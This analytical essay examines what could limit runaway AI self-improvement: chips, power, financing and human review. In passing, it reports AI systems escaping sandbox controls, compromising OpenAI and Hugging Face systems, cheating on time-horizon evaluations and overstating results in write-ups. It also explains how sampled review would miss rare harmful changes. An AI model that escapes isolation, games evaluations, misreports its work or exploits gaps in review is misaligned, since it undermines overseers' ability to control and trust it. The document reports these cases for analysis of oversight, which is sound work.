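The best-documented estimate of the software loop was a little under 0.6, which is too weak alone to pass the threshold of 1. A hardware loop of slightly more than 0.4 would also be too weak alone, but the two together would pass it. An estimate that covers only software can therefore understate the feedback.

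The hardware loop might not need much help from AI to reach 0.4. Under Moore's law, the return to research was about 5. If that held, and more transistors translated fully into more compute, an extra 1 per cent of AI effort at a lab would have to raise chip research effort by only about 0.08 per cent. But the old return probably won't hold. Memory density has barely improved over the past decade, according to CNAS. Chip designers also gained a lot by using less precise arithmetic, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI thinks they have already made most of the easy gains, because the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

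The inequality also leaves out how long each round takes, which is the biggest difference between hardware and software. A lab can install a better algorithm on all its chips at once, and even a new pretraining run takes only months, but a hardware improvement reaches the lab only after someone has made the new chips.

Improving the design is the faster of the two hardware routes. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) proposes a system in which language models invent chip designs and an automated pipeline evaluates thousands of them a week. It predicts far better results once models train on chipmakers' private knowledge, but this prediction comes from advocates of the approach. Even a perfect design must still be manufactured, and TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship.

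After that, a better design could spread quickly, because the stock of chips is growing so fast. If the stock starts at 100 units of computing capacity and grows 2.5-fold in a year, factories add 150 units. If AI produced a design that doubled the performance of every chip made that year, they would add 300, and the total would reach 400 instead of 250, a gain of 60 per cent without any extra factories.

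The production route is much slower. AI might first help existing factories to waste less. The Korean report *SK Hynix Sold Out to 2029* (Kwon and Park, 2026) says that the share of usable chips in SK Hynix's newest memory has already exceeded the company's target. Raising such a share from 70 to 90 per cent would yield 29 per cent more chips from the same wafers, but the share can never exceed 100 per cent. Large gains in output need new factories, and those need lithography machines that ASML is also struggling to supply. A lab that produced a better model every four months could complete six to twelve rounds of software improvement in the two to four years it takes to build one factory.

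Some of the delay comes from chipmakers' caution. TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the boom after ChatGPT, because earlier booms had ended in ruinous oversupply. SK Hynix is now building factories ahead of schedule but will open their clean rooms in stages, as demand develops. Greater confidence in demand could shorten this part of the delay. Smarter AI would not obviously help, since the manufacturers doubt that customers will still be buying in five years.

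The hardware loop is therefore unlikely to cause a takeoff within months, but it could prolong one. If rapid software progress stalled for lack of compute, it might resume when better chips arrived, and again when new factories opened.

### China as a test case

China offers some evidence about what happens to AI developers who can't get enough chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and its allies also restrict exports of the machines used to make them. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing these two sites exaggerates the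 national gap, which is about sevenfold.

China's difficulties support the sceptics' view of the supply chain. If money and political will could quickly replace ASML and TSMC, China should have done it by now. Despite a huge home market and strong government support, Huawei accounted for only about 6 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2025. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total compute by the end of that year, though the range is wide.

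Its best models have stayed within months of the American frontier, which is a problem for the sceptics. If a nation's progress depended only on its compute, a sevenfold shortage should have left it much further behind.

Suppose Chinese and American labs use equally good algorithms, and each country's leading lab has compute in proportion to the national total. The Chinese lab can match an American model once algorithms have become seven times as efficient. That takes about 21 months if efficiency triples every year, or about ten months if it grows tenfold a year, the highest published estimate. A gap of only a few months suggests that something else is helping the Chinese labs. They may spend a larger share of their chips on training, or rent chips in other countries, which the national figures would not include.

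Distillation probably helps too. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, so it can acquire some of the stronger model's skills without repeating the experiments that produced them. Suppose an American lab tries fifty training methods and finds one that makes a model much better at mathematics. A Chinese lab that trains on the resulting solutions gets part of the benefit without running the fifty experiments itself. Published papers also save it work. Nobody outside the labs can say how much of the small gap is due to distillation and how much to Chinese researchers' own ideas.

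This limits how far the case generalises, because a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, and recursive self-improvement requires some lab to build models better than any that exist. China's record shows that a shortage of chips need not keep a follower far behind. It would be much stronger evidence against a compute bottleneck if Chinese labs had repeatedly taken the lead with a seventh of the chips.

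## Will electricity, building sites or money run short?

New chips can't be used for research until they are installed in a building with enough power. In late November 2026, the largest AI data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, where the computing equipment could draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, could draw 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 824 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, and New Carlisle 1,925 MW in the same year. Epoch sometimes infers these figures from a site's visible cooling equipment, and expects about 80 per cent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

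To convert chips into megawatts, multiply the number of chips by the power each one needs, including its share of the server, and then add cooling and other overheads. Epoch counts the chips in Colossus 2 as equivalent to 1.475 million of Nvidia's H100s, so the site needs

$$\frac{1{,}246\ \text{MW}}{1.475\ \text{million}} \approx 845\ \text{watts}$$

for each. Another million H100-equivalents at the same efficiency would need 845 MW. Epoch usually assumes that a whole site needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment, which brings the total to between about 1,010 and 1,180 MW.

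AI hardware gets about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If the supply of computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, its demand for electricity will grow about 1.8-fold. The world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, so they would need about 300 GW by the end of 2029. If the United States kept its present share of AI compute, it would need about 220 GW of that. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a much lower figure of 100 GW for American AI data centres by the end of the decade. That is still close to the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025. Forecasts of 100 GW imply that the chip supply will grow more slowly or that efficiency will improve faster.

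### Why power arrives late

The United States could generate more electricity, but connecting anything large to the grid takes years. The grid operator first simulates how a new power plant or data centre would change the flow of power at peak demand, and works out which lines and equipment need upgrading. If the developer agrees to pay for the upgrades, the utility builds them. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the median power plant waited 55 months for a connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005.

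Operators mostly handle requests in order of arrival, which encourages developers to apply early and submit many requests, sometimes in several places for the same project. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to ERCOT, the grid that supplies most of Texas. The highest demand ERCOT had ever met was 85.9 GW. Many of these data centres will never be built, since developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of the connection requests they have made in the US since 2000. But a withdrawal can cause further delay, because the operator may have to redo its simulations for the projects behind it in the queue.

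Equipment and permits take time too. Grid upgrades often need large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. A developer can instead generate power on site, but that requires gas turbines, which only a few companies make, and usually a pollution permit.

### Ways round the queue

When Elon Musk's xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed gas turbines with a capacity of 422 MW rather than wait for more grid power. Ostrovsky notes that xAI once brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days. But levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked near the turbines. Solar panels are cleaner, but today's battery systems run down after a few hours, so they can't power a data centre through several dark days.

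A more promising idea is to use the grid's spare capacity. Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. According to Ostrovsky, the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent. That is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. This is harder than it looks, because data centres need high, steady power, especially for training.

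Developers can also build abroad, but few countries have room for tens of gigawatts. Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that 30 GW would take about 25 per cent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. Developers could also spread one training run across many sites. Epoch has sketched a 10 GW run over a dozen data centres linked across thousands of kilometres. No single place would then have to supply 10 GW, which is more than the roughly 7 GW that the largest American power plant can generate.

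### Why developers will pay almost anything for power

Ostrovsky thinks US electricity supply will probably keep up, mainly because energy is cheap compared with the hardware that uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the hardware lasts five years and everything else lasts fifteen, the capital costs about $6.9 billion a year. With 20 per cent extra for cooling, a site running at full power uses about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $1.05 billion at 10 cents each. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total annual cost by only 13 per cent.

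Leaving the hardware idle for a year would waste about $6 billion worth of its useful life. A developer can therefore pay twice the normal price for electricity from on-site turbines and still save money by starting sooner.

This shows that developers will pay for power, but not that they will get it in time. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, calling electricity the most acute constraint on American computing capacity. Epoch AI itself expected power to run short before chips when it published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* in 2024.

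So far, developers have found enough power. The record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, the largest site would exceed 4,000 MW by spring 2028, well above the 2,263 MW planned for Fairwater. The gap suggests a slowdown, though a bigger site could still appear, because Epoch counts only projects already under construction and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Power is more likely to delay the build-out at times than to set its overall pace, since memory and processors are already scarce.

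### Local opposition

Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $224 billion of capital investments in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and were expected to invest $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The cancelled projects come to about 7 per cent of the four companies' investment over those three years. That share probably overstates the effect of local opposition, because a developer turned away by one town can often build in another.

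Opposition could grow, though. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* reports that US household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, and attributes the increases to several causes, including demand, fuel prices and recovery from disasters. But many people blame data centres, and candidates of both parties campaigned on the issue before the November 2026 elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale. If many states stopped approving sites at the same time, developers would have fewer places to build.

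### When spending meets the size of the economy

Money sets a firmer limit than electricity. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. If GDP stayed the same, that share would grow as follows:

| Yearly growth in spending | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
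|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (the four big cloud companies in 2026) | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Twofold | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| Threefold (OpenAI's spending on compute) | 2% | 6% | 18% | 54% | 162% |

Ordinary economic growth of a few per cent a year would hardly change these figures. A single lab's present growth can't last long either. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. If that kept quadrupling every year, it would exceed US GDP within five years.

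Basil Halperin, an economist who worked with Cunningham, calls this "running out of GDP". His paper is forthcoming, but Cunningham and colleagues summarise the argument that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. The steady trends in AI progress have depended on spending growing much faster than the economy, which can't continue indefinitely unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster.

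Investors might stop funding AI well before they have to. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. The Information already describes capital as the main bottleneck.

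Lenders were still willing to finance AI computing in 2026, however. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, guarantees much of the debt. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75 per cent interest, while an unguaranteed $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

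That seems right for the next year or two, but the guarantees would be weakest when lenders most needed them. If demand for AI collapsed, Broadcom could lose chip orders and have to cover Anthropic's debt at the same time.

### Can AI pay for its own expansion?

Better models earn AI companies more revenue, which they spend on more chips to build still better models. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

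The model by Cunningham and colleagues implies a threshold for this loop too. With algorithms and data held fixed, and purchases of compute proportional to revenue, growth accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{Y,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,T} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ is the response of revenue to capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ is the response of capability to training compute, which is about 6.5. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would therefore have to raise revenue by about 15 per cent. The best models gained about 13 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, so better models alone would have to increase revenue about sevenfold a year.

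Growth in early 2026 was above that level, but better models probably didn't account for all of it, since many customers were only beginning to use AI. Growth also differed widely between companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's had reached about $50 billion by the end of November but had barely changed in two months. The loop may have been strong enough for one company for a few months, but that is weak evidence that it would be strong enough for the whole industry.

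The economy as a whole could not come close to meeting the same threshold, because GDP would have to grow about sevenfold a year. AI companies can grow that fast only while they are small enough for their revenue to come from money that customers shift from other spending.

### What a slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay AI. They assume that longer time horizons come from more training compute and better algorithms, and that finding better algorithms takes more experiment compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the rate $g$, the horizon grows at the rate

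$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1 per cent more training compute, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling that took seven months takes 14.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI completes month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaches 80 per cent reliability on such tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

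Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that each use the same algorithms at several sizes. Horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute but showed signs of levelling off at the highest levels of compute. When the forecast allowed for this, the delay to week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

Progress since then has made some of these dates look too late. GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours in mid-2026, even when METR counted its cheating as failure. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is roughly four doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach it in late 2028, soon after the slowdown is due to begin.

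Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge a bigger limitation of the forecast for the dispute about runaway self-improvement. In their model, research labour never holds progress back, an assumption that rules out a software-only explosion. In an appendix they add human staff, and halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, but they don't let AI systems add to that labour. The forecast estimates the delay on the assumption that AI labour can't make up for scarce compute, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

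A burst of software progress that lasts less than a year would run on chips that are already powered and paid for, so slow grid connections and reluctant lenders could not stop it. They would matter once the burst stalled for lack of compute, because the next stage would have to wait for new sites.

Limited money would restrict how far such stages could go. Suppose investors eventually put 10 per cent of GDP into computing, five times the present share, and prices fall by 30 per cent a year, roughly their historical rate according to Todd. After five years, investors could buy about 30 times as much computing power annually as in 2026. If spending then stayed at 10 per cent of GDP and the economy grew at its usual pace, the next tenfold increase would take about six years.

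## How much do human review and human decisions slow the loop?

A lab with enough chips, power and money still needs people to decide what to do with them. Many sceptics expect these people to set the pace of AI research, because faster AI doesn't by itself speed up the steps that a lab leaves to humans.

### Why the steps left to people come to dominate

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on work that AI can do and 10 on decisions and checks that only people make. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, more than half of them spent on the human part. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, nearly all of them spent on the human part. The project can never take less than 10 days, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

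The example assumes that the people who used to do the other 90 days of work now do nothing. If they help with the remaining steps, the ceiling is higher. Karthik Tadepalli works out how much higher in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Let $L$ be the number of human researchers and $\alpha$ the share of research tasks that AI can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity is at most

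$$\bar{R} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is again an elasticity of substitution, but between different research tasks instead of between labour and compute.

When AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, everyone can move to the remaining 10 per cent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. If $\sigma$ is 0, research needs every task in a fixed proportion, and capacity can rise to 10 times the human level. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the tasks behave like successive stages of the 100-day project. Unlimited AI labour eliminates 90 of the days, and ten times as many people finish the remaining stages in one day instead of ten, so the ceiling is 100 times the human level.

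The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the people could do alone. Tadepalli's central value for $\sigma$ is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | $\sigma$ = 0 | $\sigma$ = 0.5 | $\sigma$ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the ceiling rises without limit. Each time the human share halves, the ceiling doubles if $\sigma$ is 0 and quadruples if it is 0.5. We can therefore infer little about how fast research can go from the fact that people still do some of it. A sceptic has to argue that the human share will stop shrinking or will shrink too slowly.

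The ceiling also matters only when AI labour is very abundant. With $\alpha$ at 0.9 and $\sigma$ at 0.5, an AI workforce equivalent to ten times the human one raises capacity 11-fold, almost exactly what the lab would get if AI could do every task. With a hundred times the human workforce, capacity rises 55-fold, about half the ceiling. This helps explain why Tadepalli finds that the supply of AI labour is more likely to hold back an explosion than the tasks left to people are. In his simulations, the human share shrank too slowly for an explosion in only about 15 per cent of the draws.

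That result depends on how Tadepalli estimates the human share. He infers it from METR's time horizons and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This assumes AI takes over tasks in order of length. But a research director might need only five minutes to approve a training run, and a lab could reserve that decision for a person however capable its models became.

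The formula also overestimates how much decisions can speed up, because ten times as many directors would not approve a run in a tenth of the time. They would probably take longer. For steps like this, the tenfold limit in the first example is more realistic than the hundredfold one. On the other hand, the formula assumes AI does not help with the human tasks, but in practice it can gather the evidence and help a person decide sooner.

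### What happened when programmers wrote more code

Software companies have already made one stage of their work, writing code, much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts it. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

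More developers were contributing, so the company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If each reviewer had kept the old workload, about half of the new pull requests would have had no reviewer. The company doubled the load per reviewer and gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

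Careful human review grew much more slowly than the volume of code. People commented on about 39 per cent of pull requests before the change and 21 per cent afterwards. Because the total more than tripled, they still commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The number of reviewers grew by roughly the same factor, so each one gave about the same amount of written feedback. They handled the rest mostly by approving changes without comment.

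Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either the AI reviewers caught most of what people used to catch, or much of the human review had been catching very little. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss faults that take a long time to appear and code that works but is hard to maintain. They also can't say exactly how much of the increase in output came from AI, and put its effect between 1.5-fold and the full 2.1-fold.

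Human steps held back output more in a study that Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. Yet developers started only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. The economists attribute this gap to human steps, such as reviewing changes and launching apps, that had stayed the same.

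The contrast between 180 and 30 per cent exaggerates the loss a little. Agents that work alone can't release software directly, so the economists did not calculate their effect on releases, and 140 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with 30. If making coding 2.4 times as productive leads to 1.3 times as many releases, Amdahl's law implies that coding made up about 40 per cent of the work behind each release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about two thirds.

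This is a rough calculation, because some of the extra code may have been for experiments that nobody meant to release. But it shows how a large gain in one stage can become a small gain overall. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided this by using AI in the next stage too. Reviewing a code change is easier to delegate to AI than deciding whether a product is ready for its users, and AI research includes both kinds of step. A lab has to win over customers when it releases a new model, but not when it speeds up its own training program.

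### What people still do inside the labs

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the company's engineers now spend much of their time directing and reviewing it. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as a result, citing Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Those bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so Claude can catch some bugs that people miss, but the test didn't measure how often the reverse happens.

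People also choose which problems to work on, decide which results to trust and judge when an approach is a dead end. In an Anthropic experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the performance gap in a week. Claude agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which Anthropic considers their only meaningful contribution. However, somebody also had to find out that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models before the company relied on it.

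Choosing which projects to pursue takes more effort when AI makes it easier to generate ideas. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue. Managers have to divide the chips between these projects, and between research and paying customers. An AI could recommend how to divide them, but the right answer depends partly on the company's goals, and a lab has good reason to keep control of its most expensive resource.

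Checking results takes time as well, since agents' write-ups can overstate what they found. But people don't have to check everything. Suppose an AI makes 300 similar mistakes among many thousands of code changes, and people inspect a random 1 per cent of the changes. The chance that they find at least one of the mistakes is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

Reviewers who inspect a random 1% of changes can deal with a common fault in little time if, after finding one instance, they look for the others. The same inspection would miss a single disastrous change 99 times in 100. A lab can therefore cut routine review a great deal without losing much quality, but this makes it much more exposed to rare, serious failures.

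Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because each person would direct far more work than before. The formula supports this up to a point, since a lab that is 90 per cent automated can still become ten or a hundred times more productive. But runaway self-improvement needs something close to a separate scenario that Anthropic describes, where AI systems build their own successors and the pace depends only on the supply of compute or the discovery of more efficient algorithms.

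### Slowing down on purpose

People still do some steps because AI can't yet do them well, and better AI will presumably take these over. People do other steps because the lab wants a human in control. Better AI doesn't automatically justify removing people from those steps, and may be a reason to add more steps like them.

OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause began on 20 September 2026, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

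It was the company's second pause in two months. In August it had stopped some training after what ABC News called an "autonomous cyberattack" (*OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal security tests, the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

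OpenAI has since made human approval a more regular part of training. Before the September pause ended, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour.

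The Chinese report *OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training*, by Bu Shuqing, describes the procedure that OpenAI is introducing:

1. The training team writes the safety documentation, covering the model's training, its isolation from other systems and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond.
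3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

The second and third steps take up people's time on every run, even when nothing is wrong. The automatic pause causes no delay unless an alert goes unanswered. A lab could speed up the reviews by having AI draft the documents, but this wouldn't speed up the veto unless the lab's leaders stopped reading the documents.

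In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The Japanese report *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures* (2026) adds that training now runs without an internet connection, and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, however, the decision to restart took 11 days.

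These measures have not slowed OpenAI much so far. The September pause lasted 3 per cent of a year. The company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Even if monitoring added that much to the cost of all its research, a lab whose computing power grew 2.5-fold a year would make up the loss in under two and a half months.

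California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI add some duties, mainly to manage and disclose risk, but neither makes a lab wait for government permission before each training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with both, and covers assessing and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The framework also depends on legal thresholds for compute, as OpenAI notes. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer could match today's frontier models with a ninth of the compute in two years, so models below a fixed threshold would gradually become more powerful.

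### Will institutions or competition set the pace?

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case that institutions will limit the speed of AI. They distinguish inventing AI methods from turning them into products, which is slower, and from getting people and organisations to adopt them, which is slower still. Electric power, for example, did little for factories until owners redesigned whole buildings and production lines around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence of safety. They also expect people to stay in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

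This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and most of the economy. It is weaker for recursive self-improvement, because an AI lab can use its own product without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, and its staff know the technology better than anyone. Claude wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's code before February 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. That change took about 15 months, while factories took decades to switch to electric power.

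Even eager organisations take time to adapt. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by only about 12 per cent when they first used AI, and most of the gain came with further use. The doubling took ten months despite unlimited budgets for AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Frictions like these might delay a takeoff by months, which matters if the takeoff would last less than a year.

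A second reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that labs under pressure will drop human review. Some software companies already have. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that one company, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." It also describes developers who insist that people must remain accountable at every step.

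Review has also declined in open-source AI research, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of code changes that showed no sign of AI, and the typical rate for AI-assisted changes was 8 points lower. Among "fleet operators", whose work shows the most automation, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Even in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, reviewers had looked at only about half of this group's changes. But reviewers became less thorough with everyone's work. By June 2026, they wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on other changes.

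Dropping code review is less risky than dropping the approval of a dangerous training run, because a bad code change usually wastes only some of a lab's time and money, and the lab can undo it. Competition also gives labs a reason to keep any check that saves them from wasting weeks of computing on a faulty experiment. It mainly pushes labs to drop checks that protect other people, or that guard against failures too rare to show up in a lab's results.

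The pressure on those checks would grow as AI sped up. Suppose two equally good labs each need four months for a round of improvement, and one of them adds 12 days of human review to every round. The review slows that lab by about a tenth, from 3 rounds a year to 2.7. If AI cut the four months to 12 days during a takeoff, the same review would halve the lab's speed, and it would complete 15 rounds a year while its rival completed 30.

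*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and proposed that all frontier labs show that their safeguards work before they cross agreed limits. OpenAI has not yet set the limits or explained how a lab would pass the checks. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. OpenAI's decision to stop alone for 11 days is evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always keep a lab from pausing, but it is weak evidence that any lab would accept running at half its rival's speed for a year.

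## Is AI research already speeding up because of AI?

People, chips and unreliable agents all hold AI research back, but AI may still be speeding it up. The first careful experiment suggested the opposite. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster, according to a later analysis by METR's Kwa (2026).

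The slowdown is out of date because those developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But their misjudgement is still relevant, since many later figures rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR ran another trial in late 2025, but a randomised trial works only if developers will do some of their tasks without AI. If they refuse, or withhold the tasks where AI would help most, the trial can measure AI's effect only on the remaining work. According to Kwa, developers now want to use AI so much that METR can't measure its effect this way.

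METR therefore also surveys people about their work. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR expected such a gap because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

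Even the estimate of 1.4 to 2 times may be too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to examine the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial, which found a slowdown. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be typical.

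### What Anthropic's productivity figures measure

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. This is weak evidence that research has sped up, because an engineer who used to spend four hours typing code could now spend the same four hours describing, reading and correcting it.

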